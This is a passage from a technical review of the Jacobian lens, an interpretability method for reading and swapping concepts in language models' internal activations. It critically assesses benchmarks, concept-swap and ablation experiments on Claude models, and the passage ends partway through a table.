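Some of the tuned lens's poor performance therefore comes from the benchmark, which looks for a word that, by design, isn't the predicted output. "Mars" still appears in the tuned lens's list in some layers, as do "big" and "nine" on two other prompts, but they rank below likely outputs. Deleting the model's own top predictions from every list before ranking the rest would be a fairer test of how much the trained map preserves. But a list full of likely outputs is still a drawback for someone who wants to read intermediate steps without knowing them beforehand.

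The template lens, which is also fitted to what comes next, does much better than the tuned lens. On the 50 multihop prompts, it recovered intermediates slightly more often than the J-lens. Its word list is much shorter than the model's vocabulary, so intermediates may rank in the top ten more easily. Still, the result suggests that a decoder can find intermediates without the Jacobian.

### Predicting the next token

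The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's own next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens is the worst of the three through most of the network.

The way the J-lens is built makes this likely. A word that might come up three sentences later competes with the next word, and common tokens such as commas get no boost from a constant term. Averaging over texts also removes prompt-specific effects, which often determine the next word.

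The Anthropic researchers call the result "a feature rather than a defect". They argue that the directions that best anticipate the output differ from those that best expose the computation behind it. They add that intervening along J-lens vectors had larger effects than intervening along the other lenses' vectors. Barez and colleagues similarly describe the J-lens as intended to show what a model is computing rather than what it will predict.

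Poor next-token prediction isn't a good reason to reject the J-lens, but it isn't evidence that the J-lens shows the computation either, because a lens that returned random words would also predict badly. The same applies to results from small models. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens was worse at recovering the model's top next token at all 11 layers tested, which leaves open whether it finds intermediate steps in that model.

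### Chance and association

A lens has many chances to hit the target, since the concept may appear at any layer. With 25 layers and $k = 10$, the lists contain at most 250 different tokens, which is 0.25% of a vocabulary of 100,000. Chance hits are more likely at larger $k$, and at $k = 1{,}000$, random lists at 25 layers would contain a given word about 22% of the time. But the logarithmic scale gives these high values of $k$ little weight, so with $K = 1{,}000$, a lens that returned random lists would score only about 0.03.

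Words merely associated with the topic are a bigger problem. "Webs" is so closely tied to "spider" that a decoder could pass the spider test by listing words related to the prompt, even if the model never inferred the animal from the description. The J-lens does return such words. In the Gemma 3 4B example from *J-Space*, "spiders" ranks first in layers 22 to 24, and layer 25 shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". "Legs" is part of the expected completion, but "claws" is unrelated to it. The article points out that a list containing "spider" looks convincing because we already know the intended answer.

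The benchmark measures how often the right word appears anywhere on the lists, so it doesn't penalise a lens for also listing wrong words such as "claws". Someone who doesn't know the intermediate step has to pick it out of up to 250 candidates, and pass@$k$ doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

The benchmark's controls rule out only some of the other explanations for a correct readout. Excluding words that appear in the prompt rules out simple copying, and excluding the output rules out next-token prediction. Testing all three lenses on the same prompts shows that the J-lens's lead isn't due to easier questions. However, a lens could also win this comparison by being better at picking up associations.

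A stricter control would compare the intermediate step with words that are as closely associated with the prompt but play no part in the solution, such as "silk" or "fly" for the spider. Another control would keep the clue and change the task. If "spider" ranks equally high when the prompt mentions an animal that spins webs but asks for the fifth word of the sentence, its high rank is only weak evidence that the model uses it to answer the question about legs.

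One example in *Verbalizable Representations* comes close to the first control. The prompt contains a history of choices between A and B that ends in A, a statement that the last outcome made the model either happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and then answer with a single letter. At the prompt's final period, the J-lens shows "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both versions name both strategies, so a list of words associated with the prompt would include both each time. This is good evidence that the readout reflects which strategy the model has selected, though it comes from one illustrative example rather than a large set of prompts.

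### An arithmetic sequence

Problems with several steps allow another check, because the intermediate results should appear in order. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it correctly evaluates as 49. The natural intermediate results are 21 and 42, neither of which is in the prompt.

At the last token of the prompt, all three numbers are missing from the top of the readout for roughly the first third of the layers. They then climb together until about 71% of the model's depth, where 21 reaches first place. The number 42 reaches first place about 8 percentage points later, and 49 does so only in the final layers.

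The joint rise of 21 and 49 isn't evidence that the model has computed anything. If the model works through the steps in order, it can't compute 49 before 21, yet both rise at the same time. Perhaps most two-digit numbers rise once the model recognises a sum. Tracking a number with no role in the problem, such as 35, would test this. It's also unsurprising that 49 comes last, because the last layers always show the output.

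The remaining evidence is that 21 comes before 42, which is hard to explain by association because both numbers are related to the same expression. The gap of 8 points is small, only two of the 25 sampled layers. This order would be weak evidence by itself, but patching experiments that don't use the lens found that the two numbers affect the answer at about the same depths where the lens shows them.

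### Thinking of one thing while copying another

In the tests described so far, the intermediate step helps produce the output. The Anthropic researchers also tested whether the lens can detect something unrelated to what the model is writing. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and read the activations at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. Other layers showed words for the mental activity, such as "imagine" and "thinking". In the last layers, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word being copied.

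When the instruction was instead to evaluate 3² − 2, the readout at the same token went from "arithmetic" to "nine", then to "seven". Neither number is in the prompt, so copying can't explain them.

The researchers then ran many trials with different instructions. They counted a trial as positive if the target was the top word at any layer and any position in the copied text.

| Instruction | How often the target reached the top |
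| --- | --- |
| None, target not mentioned | Almost never |
| Concentrate on X | On a substantial share of trials, generally more in larger models |
| X mentioned without an instruction | Almost as often as with "concentrate" |
| Don't think about X | About as often as when mentioned |
| X is irrelevant to this task | Well below the rate when mentioned, but above zero |

The near-zero baseline shows that the copied sentence doesn't make the target appear in the readout by itself. The prompt with the instruction to concentrate also names the target, so comparing it with the baseline can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the mention. The mention condition tests this, and mentioning the target accounts for most of the effect. A concept in the readout may therefore be left over from an earlier part of the prompt.

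The model thinks about X no more when told not to than when the prompt merely mentions X, so there is no sign that the prohibition itself backfires. The researchers nevertheless compare the results to the "white bear" effect, in which people think of something more often when told not to.

A concept reaches the top of the readout much less often when the prompt calls it irrelevant than when the prompt only mentions it. This is the best evidence that instructions affect the readout. Both prompts contain the concept, so the readout evidently isn't just a record of which words occurred earlier.

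A third task asked the model to keep track of the number of characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the lens returned "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". This time the researchers counted wrong answers too, by taking every case in which the top word was a number and measuring how often it matched the true width. For Opus 4.5, this precision ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the instruction. Some of the errors may come from the model miscounting and others from the lens. Even so, precision is a better guide than pass@$k$ to how far to trust a number in a readout when the answer isn't known.

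### The same text with a different question

Another experiment changes only the question that precedes a passage. One passage leads up to an adjective. If the question asks for the next word, the model supplies an adjective ("unacceptable"), but the word "adjective" doesn't appear in the readout's top ten tokens at any position in the passage. If the question asks what part of speech the next word will be, "adjective" or a related token appears in the top ten at three positions. The researchers found the same pattern for verb tense, British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone.

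The passage is identical, so its associations can't explain the difference, but the question's might, because "part of speech" is closely associated with "adjective". If "noun" and "verb" appeared just as often, the readout would reflect the subject of the question rather than the model's answer. The next-word condition is easier to interpret. The model's prediction fits the property every time, even though the lens shows the property's name at few or no positions, so the model can use information that the readout doesn't name.

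A readout can also name a property that the text doesn't have. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript and asked it to imagine that the code was written in Python. They compared how strongly the J-lens vector for "python" was active with the output of a linear probe trained to distinguish real Python from other code. They removed the probe's J-space component to keep the two measurements separate.

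The test covered four properties, with 24 stimuli each. The instruction typically raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six, but "past" stayed far down the readout.

"Python" in a readout thus doesn't mean that the model has identified the code in front of it as Python. The word might appear because the model is imagining, or because the instruction mentions Python. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it has no condition that mentions Python without asking the model to imagine anything.

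### Readouts that make no sense

All these tests check for a word chosen in advance. Most positions in ordinary text have no such target, so the only check there is whether a person can make sense of the words the readout lists. The Anthropic researchers say that the top words in the workspace layers usually name recognisable concepts relevant to the task. They also say that they can't make sense of the words at some positions and layers, and haven't studied systematically how often this happens.

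They suggest three possible causes: noise from averaging the Jacobians, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. A better average might remove the noise, and a lens for longer phrases might name the concepts that need more than one token, but neither would help people recognise content that is already there.

The published examples can't show how reliable a typical readout is without a failure rate. The researchers chose the six prompts in their side-by-side comparison to illustrate where the other lenses fail. One could estimate the rate by drawing positions at random and asking people to pick the text each readout came from out of a set that also includes several unrelated texts. This would also guard against hindsight, since people can connect almost any ten words to a passage they have just read.

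## Experiments that swap or insert one concept

If the model uses a concept that appears in a readout, replacing that concept in the activations should change the answer, as it did when "ant" replaced "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes many such experiments. Most swap one concept for another, and a few insert a concept that wasn't there.

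### The coordinate swap

To exchange two concepts, one first has to measure how much of each the activation contains. Let $v_s$ be the J-lens vector of the source concept ("spider") and $v_t$ that of the target ("ant"), and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. The two amounts are

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad V^\dagger = (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The matrix $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It finds the combination $Vc$ of the two vectors that comes closest to the activation $h$. The swap exchanges the two entries of $c$, an operation written $\sigma$, and puts the result back:

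$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

For example, take $v_s = (1,0,0)$, $v_t = (0.6,0.8,0)$ and $h = (2,0.4,3)$. Only $v_t$ has a second entry, so $0.8\,c_t = 0.4$ and $c_t = 0.5$. The first entry then requires $c_s + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 2$, so $c_s = 1.7$. The swap turns the coordinates $(1.7, 0.5)$ into $(0.5, 1.7)$, and the activation becomes

$$0.5\,v_s + 1.7\,v_t + (0,0,3) = (1.52, 1.36, 3).$$

The third entry stays at 3 because neither vector has any component there.

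Plain inner products would overstate how much "ant" the activation contains. The inner product of $h$ is 2 with "spider" and 1.52 with "ant", but most of the 1.52 comes from the overlap between the two vectors. The pseudoinverse accounts for this overlap.

The formula simplifies to

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s),$$

which shows that the size of the edit depends on the difference between the two coordinates. If the activation contains little "spider" to begin with, the swap changes little, whatever role the concept plays in the model.

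When the two vectors have the same length, as here, the swap is a reflection and preserves the length of the activation (the squared length is 13.16 before and after). The researchers sometimes double the edit. In the example, this gives coordinates of $-0.7$ and $2.9$, so the "spider" coordinate becomes negative and the activation becomes longer.

The researchers apply the swap at every token position and usually across a band of layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* applies the same protocol to other models. Repeating the edit makes sense because the prompt still contains "webs", and later layers could recompute "spider" from it. Swapping again at each layer would undo the previous swap, so the method presumably holds the coordinates at their swapped values.

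### Changing what the model reports

In the simplest experiment, the Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and then name it in one word. When the category was sports, the model said "Soccer", which also ranked high in the readout just before the answer. When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in its internal representations, the model said "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, using only targets outside the model's ten likeliest answers, and the swap reliably moved the target towards the top.

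This result is weak evidence that the model was thinking of soccer in any interesting sense. The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is by definition the direction that makes the model more likely to output "Rugby", so adding it should have roughly this effect.

A second experiment separates the edit from the answer. The researchers told the model that a thought may have been implanted in its activations and asked what it detected. They also began its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. Without any edit, the most likely name was "elephant". That word already ranked near the top of the readout while the model was reading the question, so the researchers suspected that the model was drawing its answer from positions in the question.

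They therefore added a single J-lens vector to the activations on the user's message:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

With the vector for "lightning" injected, the model reported lightning. It didn't say the word earlier in its reply, so the vector doesn't simply make the model say "lightning" as soon as it can. The model apparently retrieves the concept at the point in the text where it is relevant. The experiment covered 100 concepts at a range of strengths $\alpha$, and the model named the injected concept in most trials.

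The researchers supplied the claim that the model had detected something, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can detect tampering. The model might just name whatever noun is most available at that point. Asking it to name any word that comes to mind, without mentioning implanted thoughts, would show how much of the result depends on the question about introspection.

### Changing an unspoken intermediate

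The spider swap is a better test because the output isn't one of the swapped words. Adding the vector for "ant" should make the model more likely to say "ant", but the definition of the J-lens gives no reason to expect "6". Other swaps change the output just as indirectly.

| Task | Swap | Output before | Output after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legs of the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | "8" | "6" |
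| Second line of a rhyming couplet | "fight" for "light" | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Antonym of 小 ("small"), asked in Chinese | "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" | 大 ("big") | 长 ("long") |
| Repeat or switch a choice after a happy outcome | "repeat" words for "switch" words | "A" | "B" |

The couplet's first line is "The soldier marched into the night," and at the start of the second line, the readout shows "fight". The swap changes the end of the second line and also changes the word before it from "coming" to "morning". The model evidently uses the planned rhyme to choose the words that lead up to it.

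The Chinese example is harder to interpret. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that he expects the vectors for an English word and its Chinese translation to overlap substantially. If so, swapping the English words also swaps some of the Chinese ones, and the model doesn't need to translate anything.

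Nanda finds the repeat-or-switch example especially convincing. In this example, the readout at the prompt's final period shows "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. When the researchers replaced each prompt's strategy words in the activations with the other prompt's, the answer changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. Nanda sees no good reason for a model that only predicts the next token to represent a strategy at a period, and he has no good alternative explanation for why changing the strategy there should change the answer.

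The researchers chose these four examples, so the examples don't show how often such swaps work. To measure the success rate, the researchers used 50 two-hop questions like the one about the spider. They swapped the intermediate concept for a random alternative from the same category and counted a success only if the alternative's answer became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

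These rates are high for such a strict criterion, since general damage to the activations would rarely produce the one answer that fits the new intermediate. The difference between models is less certain. If each question was one trial, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the other two.

### One swap and several questions

If a J-lens vector represents a concept that many parts of the model can use, the same swap should change the answers to different questions in different ways. The Anthropic researchers tested this with prompts about France's capital, language or continent. They replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, using the same edit each time, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

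The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four items and four questions in each category. Each category has 12 ordered pairs of items to swap, so the 16 questions give $12 \times 16 = 192$ trials. The swap put the expected answer first in 76 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%).

The average combines very different success rates across categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded. Swaps between months sometimes succeeded, swaps between animals rarely did, and none of the 48 swaps between number words did. Anthropic's plain-language summary uses "France" to illustrate the flexible use of concepts, and that example comes from by far the most successful category.

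The edits failed most often when the source concept was weak in the unedited activations. The researchers measured its strength as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the positions of the word and the answer. This "workspace loading" was highest for countries and lowest for number words, and it predicted success well.

They give two possible explanations for the number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them in J-space-like directions that don't match the vectors of the number tokens. The swap formula suggests a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, because a low loading usually means a small $c_s$ and therefore a small edit. In most failures the model still gave the original answer, often with the target's answer further down the list, as expected if the edit pushed in the right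 direction but not far enough. Doubling the strength made some of these swaps succeed. Comparing the categories using edits of equal size would show how much of the difference between them remains.

A swap might also fail here because the word "France", unlike "spider", is in the prompt, so the model can begin to retrieve facts about France in layers below the band that the researchers edit. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept's J-lens vector.

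### Does the intermediate already contain the answer?

The most obvious objection to the spider result is that the vector for "spider" may partly encode "8" and the vector for "ant" may partly encode "6". Swapping the animals would then also swap the answers, and the model wouldn't have to look up the number of legs.

To test this, the Anthropic researchers compared two swaps on the two-hop questions at different depths. One exchanged the intermediates, such as "spider" and "ant", and the other exchanged the answers, such as "8" and "6". Suppose the vector for "spider" overlaps with "8" by 0.2, the vector for "ant" overlaps with "6" by 0.2, and there are no other overlaps. An activation that consists of one unit of "spider" then has coordinates of 0.2 for "8" and 0 for "6". Swapping either the animals or the numbers changes these to 0 and 0.2. If swapping the animals works because of this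 overlap, the two swaps should be effective at the same depth.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The researchers conclude that the model represents and uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. The comparison covers only trials where the intermediate swap succeeded, so it doesn't explain the 30% where that swap failed, but those trials aren't evidence for this conclusion.

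Nanda considers a subtler version of the objection. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could find a general direction for Frenchness and, in parallel, a direction for capital cities. If the vector for "Paris" were roughly the sum of the two, the model would get the answer by adding them, without first identifying France and then retrieving its capital. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer because it would change the Frenchness part of the sum.

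He thinks this is unlikely, because "France" and "Paris" would then contain the same Frenchness, and swapping either should work about equally well. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate works much better. But when he and his colleagues tried some of the prompts on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps had comparable effects, so the simpler explanation remains possible for those prompts.

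A set of swaps on an arithmetic problem is harder to explain by smuggling. Sonnet 4.5 correctly completes "(4+17)\*2+7=" with 49, with 21 and 42 as intermediate results. Across the upper half of the layers, the researchers swapped several concepts that appeared in the model's activations.

| Concept replaced | Replacement | Answer that fits the replacement | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 63 | 70 | Becomes the top prediction |
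| 21 | 63 | 133 | Becomes the top prediction |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 70 | Becomes the top prediction |
| 7 | Another number | Shifted accordingly | Much more likely, but 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 | Another number | Shifted accordingly | Almost none |

The first two rows both swap in 63 but give different answers. When 63 replaces 42, the model adds 7 and gets 70. When 63 replaces 21, the model doubles it, adds 7, and gets 133. If the vector for 63 contained a ready-made answer, that answer probably wouldn't depend on which number 63 replaced. This is the best evidence in the paper that later layers compute with the swapped-in concept.

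The last row also fits the failure of the number-word swaps. In both cases the numbers come from the prompt, and swapping their J-lens vectors has little effect. The researchers infer that the first addition happens outside J-space. By the time a J-lens vector for an intermediate result is available, the model has already used the 4 and the 17 in some other form.

### Splitting a concept into two parts

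The successful swaps show that J-lens vectors can change the model's answer, but many other directions might do so equally well. To establish that J-space has a privileged role, the Anthropic researchers had to compare it with whatever else represents the same concept, so they needed concept vectors obtained without the lens.

In the experiment on reports, the researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by each concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit to split the difference into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounts for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

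For two-hop reasoning, they built a vector for each intermediate from prompts that imply it in different ways and ask different questions about it. The vector for China, for example, was the average activation over prompts that hint at China without naming it, minus the average over all intermediates. This time they used 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explain 10% to 15% of the variance.

The researchers repeated the swaps with each part. The report column shows the share of trials in which the target reached the top five answers. The reasoning column shows the share of 90 questions on which the target's answer ranked first.

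| What the researchers swapped | Report | Two-hop reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The report column is less informative, though it looks more impressive, because some of the difference between 59% and 5% results from how the split is made. Once gradient pursuit has fitted the J-lens vector of the concept's name, the remainder has almost no inner product with that vector. A small push along the remainder therefore has almost no average effect on the name's score, and the report test measures only whether the model says the name.

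In the report experiments, the researchers rescaled all edits to the same magnitude, which could have exaggerated the J-space component's effect. This component has 6% to 7% of the variance and so about a quarter of the original vector's length, while the remainder has nearly the full length. Rescaling therefore made the J-space component almost four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it naturally is. The injection version of the experiment mostly removes this concern, because injecting the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength, while the J-space component did nearly as well as the raw J-lens vectors.

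In two-hop reasoning, the model doesn't have to output the concept's name, so the built-in advantage is smaller. The J-space component works as well as the raw vectors, even though it comes from a concept vector built without the lens. But the remainder also changes the answer in more than a quarter of the trials. This could mean either that the model also computes with representations outside J-space, or that later layers use the remainder to reconstruct the concept inside J-space.

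Clamping tests the second possibility. The researchers first ran the model unedited and recorded the intermediate's J-space coordinates. They then swapped the remainder while holding these coordinates at their recorded values. If the remainder works by changing what later layers write into J-space, clamping should block its effect. The swap's success rate fell from 28% to 6%, and the researchers conclude that the remainder acts mostly through J-space.

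This is good evidence, but the clamp itself could affect the result. Suppose the question implies China and the researchers swap in the remainder for France. The recorded coordinates still contain "China", and the clamp restores them whenever the model changes them. The remainder might influence the answer by a separate route, but the restored "China" coordinates could outweigh it. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could remove the intermediate concept's coordinates instead of restoring them, then swap the remainder. If the model then often gave the answer for France, part of the computation would bypass J-space.

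### Activations that wouldn't occur naturally

When an experiment replaces "spider" with "ant", the J-space part of the activation represents an ant, but most of what the model represents about the animal lies outside the J-space and still fits a spider. No ordinary text would produce this mixture, so the model's response to it may not reflect how the model normally works.

Nanda expects errors in the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to matter more for interventions than for readouts. Because a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses for a concept, removing the vector leaves part of the concept behind. A stronger intervention can compensate, but it also adds more of whatever the vector contains by mistake.

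Damage of this kind can easily explain why a swap fails, but it doesn't explain success well, because damage alone wouldn't make the model particularly likely to output "6" or 133. The more serious worry is that an unnatural activation could produce the right answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen when an experiment replaces an activation's component along a chosen direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is $1$ for prompts about spiders and $-1$ for prompts about ants, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the number of legs the model gives, but it is $0$ in every normal prompt. The direction $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ mixes the two.

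The spider activation is $(1,0)$ and the ant activation is $(-1,0)$. Their components along $u$ differ, so replacing the spider's component with the ant's changes the activation to

$$(1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to $-1$, and the answer may change to "6". The direction $u$ passes both tests, since it distinguishes spiders from ants and changing it changes the answer. But it distinguishes them through the first coordinate, which has no effect on the answer. The answer changes only because the swap also changes the second coordinate, which normally carries no information about the animal.

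Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the importance of this example in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations most people would consider correct can also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

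J-lens vectors are less vulnerable than directions trained to make such replacements succeed, because a direction with no average effect on later layers contributes nothing to any J-lens vector. If later layers ignored the first coordinate in every text, the lens would leave it out, and the example couldn't arise in this form.

But the averages cover many texts, while a swap is done on a single task. One part of the "spider" vector could vary between prompts and make the model more likely to output "spider", but have no effect when the task is to count legs. Another part could affect the leg count without normally varying between animals. The swap would then work for the wrong reason, even though each part has an effect in some texts.

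Splitting a concept into two parts can create the same problem. In the example, the natural difference between the animals lies along $(1,0)$. Splitting it along $u$ gives $(0.5,0.5)$ and a remainder of $(0.5,-0.5)$. The two parts change the second coordinate in opposite directions, while the full difference does not change it at all. If swapping the J-space component worked only because of this side effect, swapping the remainder should push the model away from the new answer. In the two-hop experiment, swapping the remainder produced the new answer on 28% of questions, so the side effect can't be the whole explanation.

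The most direct way to avoid the problem is to add the full difference between the activations that two values naturally produce, rather than only part of it. The researchers did this for the same arithmetic problem on Opus 4.5. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which an intermediate result had its true value and over many in which it had another value, then added the difference between the averages to the activation at one layer. Changing the first intermediate result this way flipped the model's answer at around 71% of the model's depth, but had no effect at much earlier or later layers. Changing the second flipped the answer at around 79%, and changing the final result flipped it only in the last few layers.

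These differences contain only what varies between prompts, so the 2023 objection doesn't apply to them in the same way. The experiment supports the claim that the model uses the intermediate results in order, because the depths match those of the readouts. But the experiment moves the whole difference, including everything outside J-space, so it can't show that the J-lens vectors are the part that matters.

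### Swaps with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens and the tuned lens also assign a direction to each word, so one can use them to swap and remove concepts in the same way. The Anthropic researchers compared both with the J-lens. On multi-hop questions, removing the J-lens vector of the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens vector, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Swaps along J-lens vectors also produced the expected answer substantially more often than swaps with the other two lenses on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5.

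The removal test favours the J-lens by design, because its vectors tend towards directions with large average effects, whether or not they represent the intermediate well. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the output changed, but not whether the change made sense. The swap is a fairer test because it succeeds only if the model gives one specific answer. However, the size of each edit depends on how much of the concept each lens detects in the activation, so some of the J-lens's advantage could come from larger edits. Scaling the edits to the same length would remove this difference.

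*Verbalizable Representations* describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who used the logit lens to find the unspoken intermediate result of a multi-hop question in the middle layers, then changed the model's answer by editing the directions they had decoded. Barez and colleagues write that the logit lens and the tuned lens largely lack any use for interventions, which is too strong for the logit lens. The J-lens and the logit lens also become more alike with depth. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine similarity between their vectors for the same word climbs from near zero to around 0.7. In later layers, a logit-lens swap should therefore have much of the same effect as a J-lens swap.

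Swaps can also succeed without the Jacobian. In swaps of single-token concepts, the template lens did slightly better than the J-lens on one set of multi-hop questions and slightly worse on another. For names longer than one token, swap performance dropped sharply only for the J-lens, as readout performance did.

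## Which tasks depend on the readable part of the activations

Swapping "France" for "China" changes which capital a model names, but a model does more with a text than answer questions about it. The Anthropic researchers therefore set several tasks that need the same piece of information, edited the J-lens vector for that information, and checked which of the tasks the edit affected.

### One language and four tasks

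The experiment used eight short prose passages whose language is obvious but never named. For the Spanish passage mentioned earlier, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations across the tokens of the question.

| Task | Unedited answer | Answer after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the language | "Spanish" | "French" |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
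| Give the language's word for "hello" | "Hola" | "Bonjour" |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | "Yes" | "Yes" |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports results for four tasks across the eight passages: naming the language, reasoning from it (the questions about author, greeting and currency), continuing the passage, and detecting the foreign sentence. The language's name appears in the readout about equally often in all four. The swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had almost no effect on the other two tasks.

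The similar rates make this a good experiment because a swap has no effect if the activation contains neither concept. "Spanish" was available to swap during all four tasks, but only two of them relied on it.

*J-Space* suggests that the model has two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only one. The experiment doesn't show where the other route runs. The researchers applied the swap only at the question's positions, so attention could still bring "Spanish" over from the passage. The continuation might depend on the J-lens vector for "Spanish" at the passage's positions. Repeating the swap at every position would test this.

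### A count that appears when a question needs it

A second experiment does edit every position. When a text has lines of a fixed width, the model has to keep track of line length to know where to break the next line. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages with three different tasks, and swapped each number in the forties for the number 20 higher. The results for one passage were:

| Task | Positions with numbers in the readout | Unedited answer | Answer after the swap |
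| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the text | 0 | Breaks the line near the right column | Breaks it at the same point |
| Give the line length | 20 | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the line length | More than 20 | "F" | "S" |

The other passages followed the same pattern. The swap should have turned 46 into 66, but the answer was 65, perhaps because the readout tends to contain several neighbouring numbers at once.

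The model breaks its lines in roughly the right place, so it must have the count in some form, but the readout contained no numbers. Apparently the model doesn't represent the count as J-lens vectors for numbers. The swap also didn't move the line break, but this is weaker evidence because, with no numbers in the readout, there was almost nothing to exchange.

In the first-letter task, the model never outputs a number, yet numbers appear at more positions than when it does output one, so they can't be there just because the model is about to say one. Swapping the numbers changes the letter. The question's mention of line length might bring up numbers by association, but that wouldn't explain the effect of swapping them. Dehaene and colleagues see this as a neat demonstration that the same information can pass from automatic use to flexible access when a task requires it.

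### Naming a concept and avoiding it

A model can sometimes name a concept without relying on that concept's J-lens vector in the early workspace layers. The researchers wrote prompts that imply a concept, such as "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron ...". They asked the model to name either the country the sentence describes or one it doesn't, and removed the vector for "France" at one of two depths.

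Removing the readable part of the activations between 75% and 92% of the model's depth made the model less likely to say "France" in response to either question, which is unsurprising because those layers prepare the output. Removing it between 38% and 54% hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid that answer.

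The researchers used only the 63 prompts on which the unedited model rarely made this mistake, so almost any disturbance could have raised the error rate. As a control, they made an edit of the same size along the vector of another concept in the same category. This raised the error rate only slightly, so most of the effect is specific to the implied concept.

This result complicates a simple division between reporting and automatic processing. The model can infer France from croissants and the Louvre, and then report it, without the early vector. It needs that vector for a less usual use of the concept, choosing a different answer because of it.

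### Removing the strongest J-lens vectors

To find out what the model can do without most of its J-space content, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position. They did this across a band of layers and let the model run on. If $V$ contains the ten vectors as columns, setting the activation's projection onto each of them to zero gives

$$h' = h - VV^\dagger h,$$

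where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, as in the coordinate swap.

Some of the ten vectors may belong to words the model is about to output, and removing those would spoil almost any answer. The researchers therefore kept the vectors for every token that ranked among the ten most likely outputs in an unedited run.

This protection is incomplete because J-lens vectors overlap. In the earlier example of gradient pursuit, the vector for "spider" was $(1,0,0)$ and the vector for "spiders" was $(0.96,0,0.28)$. Suppose the activation is $(1,0,0)$ and the model is about to output "spider". The rule prevents the removal of the "spider" vector, but if the "spiders" vector is among the ten, removing it leaves $(0.08,0,-0.27)$, which reduces the projection onto "spider" by 92%.

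The researchers used light, medium and heavy ablation, which cover different ranges of layers. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range. On the 50 two-hop questions, which the unedited model nearly always answers correctly, heavy ablation reduced accuracy to almost zero. At most positions in ordinary documents, ablation disturbed the next-token prediction much less.

The researchers also show examples of document predictions that did change. In these, the right word depends on something the model must infer from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech, or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model still produced a plausible word, but one that would fit many other texts.

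### Fourteen tasks

The researchers then tested the ablated Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, without ablation, as a reference.

| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of ablation |
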